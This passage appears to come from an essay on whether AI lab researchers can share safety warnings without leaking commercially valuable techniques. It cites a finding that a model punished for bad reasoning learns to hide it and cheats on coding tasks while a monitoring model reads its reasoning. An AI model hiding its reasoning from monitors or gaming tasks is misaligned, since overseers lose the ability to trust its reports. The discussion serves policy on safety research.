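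The warning for other labs is that a model punished for its bad thoughts may learn to hide them. A friend who passed that on before publication would have helped another lab keep its models' reasoning honest, at little commercial cost to OpenAI. The details would have been worth more to a competitor. A lab that knows which programming tasks a model can cheat on, and how to fix them, can train a better coding model, and good coding models bring in a lot of money.

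Safety findings can sometimes be separated from capability findings. Researchers can often share a warning about a danger without revealing the method that produced it, but a technique that makes models do what people want is valuable to any company that sells them. Labs could let safety staff share warnings freely and require approval before they share techniques.

Such a rule would work better for papers than for conversations between friends. Someone can check a paper before it goes out, but friends answer each other's questions on the spot. An Anthropic researcher who hears the warning about hidden cheating will naturally ask how OpenAI noticed it. An honest answer might include the instructions given to the monitoring model and examples of the faulty tasks. Two researchers could get that far in ten minutes and might still think they were only discussing safety.
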